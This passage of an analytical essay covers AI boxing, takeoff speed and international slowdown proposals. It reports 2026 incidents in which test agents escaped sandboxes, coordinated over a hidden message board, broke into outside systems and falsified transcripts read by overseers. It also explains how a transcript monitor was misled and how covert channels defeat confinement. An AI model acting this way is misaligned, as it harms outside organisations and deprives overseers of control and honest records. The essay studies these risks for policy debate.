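The new program harms people if T finishes, and never harms anyone if T runs for ever. So if the perfect checker could check the new program, it would also reveal whether T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program and input, so the perfect checker can't exist.

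Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Under these assumptions, containing the machine would require the perfect checker.

The proof is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, Cambridge's existential risk research centre, points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can write a program whose behaviour they can verify, and they could in principle design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

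The proof also uses a very demanding definition of containment, in which the controller must stop everything harmful and allow everything else. A controller that stops whatever it can't prove safe could block every harmful program without contradicting the theorem. It would also block many harmless and useful ones, so its owner would again give up some usefulness for safety. A time limit removes the halting problem by guaranteeing that a program stops, but predicting what the program will do before then may take as long as running it.

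Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict some programs, and that approximate checks could make the error rate arbitrarily low, though not zero. They doubt that the strict methods engineers use for tasks like train scheduling would work on a machine whose input is the whole world. CSER agrees that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice. This practical unpredictability is the more serious difficulty at present, because nobody can interpret a frontier model's weights well enough to be sure how the model will behave.

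Small error rates also add up. Suppose a checker misses one harmful action in 10,000, at random. If a system attempts 10,000 harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. A system that learned what the checker misses would get harmful actions through much more often.

### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tested whether a person could simply refuse to let an AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the AI won only if the gatekeeper chose to release it. The first two volunteers both released it. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

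The games show that some people who expect to resist persuasion can't, but they are weak evidence about how often a real gatekeeper would give in. Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would have worked outside a game. A volunteer who let the AI out lost some money at most. A trained employee who believed lives were at stake might behave differently, and a company could require several people to agree before anyone opened the box.

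The games could also understate the danger, since a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky and could have months rather than a few hours. In the 2026 incidents, though, the agents that escaped did so through software, without having to persuade a human gatekeeper.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string of characters. The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes without internet access. Instead, many communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

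OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.)

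The agents seem to have been aiming mainly for a better test score. Many had an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Many agents already had the right flag, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

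These agents broke out in pursuit of a goal their developer had given them, not out of the desire for freedom or power that writers on boxing have often imagined. This makes the danger easier to overlook, because an owner might think a system with no ambitions of its own doesn't need a box, even though it can break out just by persisting at a hard task.

The agents defeated this box in the full sense, because they got round controls that OpenAI had put in place to isolate them. The message board was a storage channel of the kind Lampson described. It depended on a shared internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and this service had its own internet access. By the transitivity rule, OpenAI had to be able either to trust the service completely or to confine it too.

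Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings about its agents' activity and failed to act on others. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and agents reached the internet two weeks later. One of the company's teams saw signs of both in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know what those signs meant. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 8 July. By that evening the agents had a new message board. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to uncover the activity, but by then agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

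The agents also tampered with what their overseers could read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. Their account is limited because they spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the material, and didn't investigate the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

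### The four Anthropic incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar problems in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases and found nothing else as severe.

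No model had to break out in any of these cases. An outside company had built the tests and had left them connected to the internet by mistake, while the instructions told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. Each incident involved a different model:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then accessed a security company's database |
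| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September and now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt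 to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

These findings make virtual worlds look less safe than they did in theory. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, and that models may therefore assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A system developed entirely in simulations, where destructive actions harm nobody, may learn to treat the real world as another exercise. The designers of a virtual box want the system to treat the simulation as real.

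In a third kind of case, the model was given access on purpose, so no box failed. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The misconfigured tests are weak evidence of how strong a box can be. Anthropic believes that the four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and this is probably true. But the models would sometimes have attacked a closed box. Anthropic later gave its models simulated coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing the edge of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. That is a large improvement, if the models behave the same way outside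 a simulation.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which can stop a run, reliably detected the behaviour. A slower monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This test is better evidence about gatekeepers than the role-plays, since the transcript was real and the researchers could repeat the test. The result is also rather discouraging, because the agent had made no special effort to persuade anyone.

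By 2026, AI agents had defeated at least one serious box without being superintelligent. The initial period in which Chalmers hoped boxes would hold may turn out to be short. But the box at OpenAI had weaknesses that better security could have removed, and the company had already seen signs of them, so the incident doesn't show that a well-built box would fail against the same models.

### Whether boxing slows takeoff

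Boxing can slow takeoff by keeping a system from gaining compute. An unconfined system might take over or rent other people's computers and run more copies of itself there. A system that stays confined has only the chips its owner gives it. Chalmers saw this as an advantage of virtual worlds, since a system that improves itself inside one is still limited by the hardware running that world, and the owner can run the whole world more slowly.

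The events at OpenAI give some support to this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. By sharing discoveries, the agents combined the computing power of tests that were supposed to be separate. If the isolation had worked, the same models on the same chips would have been less capable.

A box can also stop a system from copying itself, and this may be one of the easier restrictions to enforce. Lampson's suggestion of limiting a channel's capacity works well here because a model's weights are large. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 1,000 gigabytes. If a research box lets out at most one gigabyte a day, a full copy would take at least 1,000 days to leave. That limit still allows hundreds of thousands of pages of text a day, but it wouldn't stop short messages, such as a password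 or a persuasive letter. It would also be hard to apply to a model that serves millions of customers.

Boxing does very little to slow an AI system that is allowed to do AI research. Recursive self-improvement does not require the internet or a robot, so the whole process can run inside the box on the owner's chips. A company with a million chips could go through most of a capabilities takeoff this way while the rest of the world noticed almost nothing. The owner could slow the process only by giving the system fewer chips or by no longer using it for research, as waiting periods require.

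A box does slow research if people have to approve each step before the next one begins. Suppose that approval takes 30 minutes and that the AI researchers keep getting faster:

| AI's working time per step | Time per step with approval | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 6 minutes | 36 minutes | 6 times |
| 36 seconds | 30.6 minutes | 51 times |

Like a waiting period, human approval therefore slows research most when takeoff would be fastest. The slowdown is smaller if the system can work on other projects while it waits. The owner also needs enough reviewers. At one minute per item, one person would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read what OpenAI's agents posted in five days. AI reviewers could keep up, but they would remove most of the delay, and another model's reasoning can mislead them, as happened with Anthropic's monitor.

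The other restrictions in a tight box also slow the system's work. Human and AI researchers work faster when they can download software, read new papers, remember last week's results and talk to colleagues. OpenAI's agents had access to the shared service because they needed it for their work. An owner under pressure from competitors will be tempted to lift these restrictions, especially as each hour of the system's work becomes more valuable.

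Outsiders can't easily tell how well a company confines its AI systems, or whether it confines them at all. A government could require confinement and have inspectors or embedded evaluators test it. This would help with careless developers, like the one that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, but not with developers that nobody can inspect.

The only clear delay from the 2026 incidents happened because a box failed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs and made its sandboxes more isolated. Nobody could plan to slow takeoff this way, because after the tests restarted, the agents were active for eleven days before an alarm exposed them, and a much stronger model could do far more damage in that time.

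## Why competing developers may not slow down

A company that boxes its models tightly, waits before using them or moves chips out of research will develop AI more slowly. If its rivals don't slow down too, a less careful developer may build the most powerful AI first, in which case the slowdown won't have made anyone safer. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

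### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the problem with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, regardless of what precautions the other teams took.

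Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is, each can gain by cutting safety. Dropping to 0.79 raises a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. At that level, the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time.

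Both teams end up worse off at a safety level of 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25, than if both had kept to complete safety (a level of 1), where each would have had 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety level to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 raises its own payoff to about 0.54, so neither can count on the other's restraint.

The danger grows when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, because precautions would leave it little chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows. Suppose the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by dropping to just under 0.2, and would do so because a 0.2 chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore chooses 0.3,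 the size of its lead.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. More teams can lower the risk, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and enmity (e) of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, since the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team that had no need to cut safety. Risk also generally falls as skill matters more. For two teams with e = 1, raising µ from 1 to 3 lowers the three risks in the top row to 0%,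 15% and 30%.

Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The results also depend on the assumptions that one winner determines the outcome, that precautions always slow a team down, and that the teams can't make binding promises. If customers preferred safer AI, some precautions would help a team win. If several companies built very powerful AI within a few months of each other, a careless runner-up could still harm a careful winner, and the model would understate the danger.

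The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, whereas a monitor checks whether rivals keep their promises, so the result isn't a good argument against monitoring. But an audit of whether developers keep their promises could also reveal their capabilities, so a regulator might have reason to keep some figures confidential.

### When one company slows down

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes two ways a company can slow down alone. It can burn a lead, slowing down only as much as it can without falling behind. Since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, this gains a few months at most. Or it can drop out of the race and let its rivals pass. It then stops adding to the danger and can put its resources into safety research that everyone can use, but the remaining companies carry on. In the race model,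 with five teams, e = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the risk falls only from 80% to 75% if one team drops out.

Companies sometimes stop for their own reasons. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause after a security failure is easier to justify to investors than one meant to prevent a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

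Amodei hopes that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that barely slow a company down, such as publishing test results, but less plausible for a long delay. Amodei acknowledges that the example works best when the company setting it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that slowed down enough to lose its lead would also lose some of its influence.

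Small delays may cost companies less than they fear. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its 14-day waiting period and postponed training run. Investors might react differently to a year-long delay.

Rivals may also distrust a slowdown proposed by the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing, and was preparing to sell shares with talk of a $30 trillion market. A rule that held every company in its current place would have suited it. Altman and Elon Musk still responded favourably, but their support won't be tested until a company has to wait. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. A law that binds every American company would address both the distrust and the antitrust risk of a private agreement, and Carlsmith is comparatively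 optimistic about regulation within one country.

### When one country slows down

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to Amodei's proposal for this reason. China's gain would depend on how far ahead the United States is and how quickly China could catch up. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led by about four to eight months in raw capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

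The second figure is larger because Chinese developers get part of their progress from American ones. They distil American models, use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and may steal models or methods. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers could still copy what already existed, but they would have to make any further discoveries themselves. Together, the two estimates imply that Chinese progress would slow to between one third and two thirds of its present pace.

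The United States could also slow down without halting. Suppose that its lead is six months, that China's pace would halve if American progress stopped, and that a partial American slowdown would reduce China's pace proportionally. If American companies worked at half speed, Chinese developers would work at three quarters of their present speed, and the lead would last two years. American companies would make one year's progress in that time instead of two, so the delay would be a year, the same as with a halt. On these assumptions, the size of the lead limits the total delay to a year, but the United States can choose when the delay happens.

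The estimates are rough judgments. Benchmarks of open-weight models suggest a lead of about three months, which would halve the available delay. Carlsmith's arithmetic suggests a longer delay. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This assumes that methods keep improving at their past rate, though a pause could slow that improvement and AI researchers could speed it up.

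A slowdown could even increase the United States' lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out another state's hackers, so China might steal superhuman AI right after the United States built it. If American companies used a slower year to improve their security, they might have a larger lead when it matters most. That weakens Leavy's objection only if the companies do improve their security.

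*America First* makes a related argument, which its author calls speculation, that pacing American companies would also slow open models elsewhere. American companies might slow their public releases much more than their internal progress by keeping new capabilities private. This would deprive followers of models to distil, but takeoff could continue inside the companies.

Recursive self-improvement makes a lead more valuable and so harder to give up. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a developer one year behind stays one year behind only while progress is steady. If the leader's research suddenly becomes ten times faster, the leader makes ten years' progress before its rival reaches the point where the leader sped up. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could respond to the Chinese threat by speeding up again if China came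 close. That would work only if American officials knew how close China was and acted before China's own research took off.

China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, and Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI. Chinese officials could reasonably take this as a request to stay behind.

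### Whether rushing always pays

People often call this kind of race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. Carlsmith argues that a race between two countries may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to slow down if the other does. In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly.

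To compare the outcomes, suppose that extinction is worth 0 to the country, a world order that it leads 1, one that its competitor leads 0.5, and a shared order 0.75. If both rush, each is equally likely to get there first. The country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Competitor slows down | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country slows down** | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

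The country does better if it matches its competitor, whether that means rushing or slowing down. With these payoffs, it should slow down if it thinks its competitor is more than 46% likely to do so. A government that assumes its rival is certain to rush will therefore rush too, which helps cause the race.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the country values a world order ruled by its competitor at less than about 0.11. If going slowly reduced the risk only to 30%, the threshold would be 0.43, so the case for mutual restraint depends heavily on how much safer the extra time makes AI. Carlsmith also warns that a country that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway, and may not even want an agreement.

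The race model and the stag hunt are compatible. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, countries choose only between going slowly and rushing, while teams in the race model can cut safety by small amounts. Even if neither side wants an all-out race, both may be tempted to go slightly faster than they agreed.

### What a delay costs

Some people wouldn't want to slow down even if all their rivals did, because of what the world would lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Amodei has seen the harm such delays can do, since his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

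Bostrom supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that rejuvenation would raise this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, with a probability x that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

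Developers can also launch later, after safety has improved. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is no more than a few years. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting achieves little if progress is very slow. In many cases he recommends moving fast until the first human-level system exists and then pausing briefly, because researchers would learn most from studying it. This advice fits a slowdown during takeoff much better than an early cap on compute.

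Carlsmith makes a similar calculation but accepts longer delays. The table shows how far the risk of an AI catastrophe must fall from 20%, in percentage points, to offset the other dangers people face while they wait. This assumes that safe superintelligence would remove those dangers completely.

| Danger while waiting | Yearly risk | Fall needed for a 1-year wait | Fall needed for a 10-year wait |
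|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a person alive today, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 2.1 | No fall is enough |
| Death of a person alive today, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Existential catastrophe from other causes, Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Bostrom calculates his death rate by spreading deaths evenly over 40 remaining years of life. Carlsmith instead divides the roughly 60 million deaths a year by a population of 8 billion. Carlsmith's figure is better for a wait of a few years, because most people alive today are likely to live for decades more. Using it, a delay of a year or two during takeoff looks worthwhile even to people who care only about those alive now, unless the delay hardly improves safety. A delay of decades is much harder to justify to them.

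Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, though in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says he wouldn't endorse leaving them out, all things considered. For anyone who gives future people much weight, the most relevant part of the table is the bottom row, which justifies far longer delays. Even so, Carlsmith rejects the idea that a 1% risk from AI justifies a pause no matter how fast safety is improving. Waiting for a formal proof of safety could expose the world to more danger than it removes.

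In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counts both Bostrom's paper and an essay by Amodei as examples. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström, who is 58, worries instead that the race will kill him before he reaches 65. His criticism applies to Bostrom's advice to hurry towards human-level AI, but not to his advice to pause once it exists.

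Restraint also carries political risks. Carlsmith worries most that an international effort could concentrate power, especially if one country enforced it through military dominance. Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states. Carlsmith still supports preparing to slow down. If humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only through restraint, refusing to consider it amounts to saying that in those scenarios "our plan is to die". But Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who would abandon technical safety research and work only on restraint.

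### Pausing now or slowing down

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want American companies to slow down, but they disagree about pausing. Amodei opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't, but its rivals might continue.

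Responding for the AI Futures Project on 1 December 2026, Lifland said the group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The group thinks American negotiators should then try very hard to reach an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, it thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

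This pause is meant to start negotiations, so Amodei's fear of authoritarian states applies to it only if the United States restarts too late. But the pause would use up part of the lead. If China needs a year to catch up and the talks fail after six months, the United States has only six months of delay left for the most dangerous part of takeoff. The pause is worth that risk if it greatly improves the chance of a deal. If the other government would have raced anyway, the pause mostly wastes time that researchers could have used better later.

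### How much time safety work needs

The most important factual disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control far-superhuman AI. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead could provide much of the time needed if Amodei is right. But if Lifland is right, one country can't slow down for long enough, and some agreement with China is probably necessary.

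The sources disagree less about the value of the first year. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, good American regulation nearly halves the risk of an AI takeover, but the risk is still 40%. Carlsmith also expects the first few years of restraint to be the most valuable for alignment research, and Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest in the first year or so after the real system exists.

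Nobody has good evidence on how quickly the risk would fall, because nobody can measure the risk itself. Researchers can measure misbehaviour in current models, and it sometimes falls fast. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the edge of its sandbox in simulated tasks where Claude Mythos 5 often had. This slightly supports Amodei's view. But Lifland is concerned with systems more capable than the people testing them, and such a system might pass a test because it recognised that it was being tested.

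Amodei also thinks there is little time left. In September 2026, he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's own steps would gain about a month at most. Even if a year or two of extra time is enough, nearly all of it would therefore have to come from other measures.

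## International limits and the problem of hidden projects

If it takes many years to learn how to control far-superhuman AI, a slowdown by American companies alone will use up their lead before they have learned how. A longer delay needs an agreement between the United States and China, and each government would want proof that the other wasn't breaking it in secret. No such agreement exists. The two most detailed proposals for one come from MIRI, which wants to halt progress, and the AI Futures Project, which wants progress to continue under supervision.

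### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Countries that sign it would promise not to build superintelligence, or do work that leads towards it, until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models in the meantime.

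The United States and China would form an Executive Council that would act only when both agreed, and other countries would join later. A technical body would set the detailed limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does at its nuclear sites.

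The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the code |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training means further training of a model after the first and largest stage. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty can't take those models back, but the separate limit on post-training would stop developers from greatly improving them. Training runs in the middle band could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be a sign of forbidden research.

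The ban starts well below the amount of compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models in August 2025, was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because a fixed cap becomes less effective as AI methods improve.

Countries would also register and monitor every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The council could limit chip production so that no country stockpiled chips for a sudden rush to build superintelligence.

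The treaty's limits on research are its most intrusive part. They would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, alternatives to machine learning, and faster AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps hundreds of them critical to frontier development. That is few enough to monitor, but Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to machine learning without attracting attention.

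Countries could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. A serious flaw in the draft is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its satellites, spies and informers, and would probably treat a veto as a warning. Negotiators could fix the flaw by letting inspections go ahead unless both governments objected.

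### Plan A

*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario for the years to 2040 that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. AI companies keep training better models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the companies stop when their AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant people. These AIs then work under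 heavy guard on how to align AIs smarter than themselves.

| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | As long as safety requires, possibly decades | To about 2040 |
| New frontier models | Banned | Allowed under a rising ceiling |
| Research into better methods | Mostly banned | Slowed, with the ideas made public |
| Stock of chips | The council may limit it | Grows enormously |

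Much of the disagreement is about how long a treaty can last. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the treaty collapses. If a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, for example, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten years but only a 21% chance of surviving thirty. MIRI's longer halt would therefore be more likely to end before researchers had finished.

But a collapse would be more dangerous under Plan A. By the mid-2030s, many companies and countries would have highly capable AIs and vast numbers of chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a single project could then reach superintelligence in secret within a week, and that fear of this would tempt others to go first. If MIRI's agreement collapsed after the same number of years, developers would have weaker models and fewer chips, and everyone would have more time to react. Plan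 A makes up for this only if its AIs have made good progress on alignment by then.

The two designs also handle deadlock differently. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no real procedures for making decisions. If one government wanted to raise the ceiling and the other thought the models were unsafe, they would have to negotiate under pressure. In MIRI's draft, a limit stays where it is until both governments agree to change it.

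### The hidden-project sum

How long a hidden project would need depends mainly on how many chips it has. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. With 16 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes:

10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

With 1,000 chips it takes 29 days. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast. The last column of the table gives their timetable for registering clusters, counted from the start of the treaty.

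| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% use | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, which are also the easiest to find, the timetable leaves an owner barely enough time to reach the banned level before registration. (The treaty text itself allows only 120 days for all of them, which looks optimistic for the smallest.)

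Plenty of existing models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a model trained with that much isn't a catastrophe. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a better test of whether a hidden project could do frontier work. At 40% utilization, that run would take about 500 years on 16 chips, eight years on 1,000 chips, and nine and a half months on 10,000 chips.

Better algorithms shrink the cluster that a hidden project needs. A project today needs about 7,900 H100s to finish a 10^26 FLOP run within a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a project three years from now could get the same result in the same time with about 290.

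| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed in three years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2,300 | 15 |
| 3-fold | 290 | 5.6 |
| 60-fold | Less than one | 1.5 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the rate of progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold. The slowest rate in the table comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose work was described earlier. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar jump would reduce the number of chips needed from 7,900 to 1,100 with little warning.

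The best argument for MIRI's limits on research is that if they slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, unregistered clusters would stay too small for about fifteen years instead of less than six. Without the limits, a treaty based on counting chips would have to cover ever smaller computers and would probably fail within a decade.

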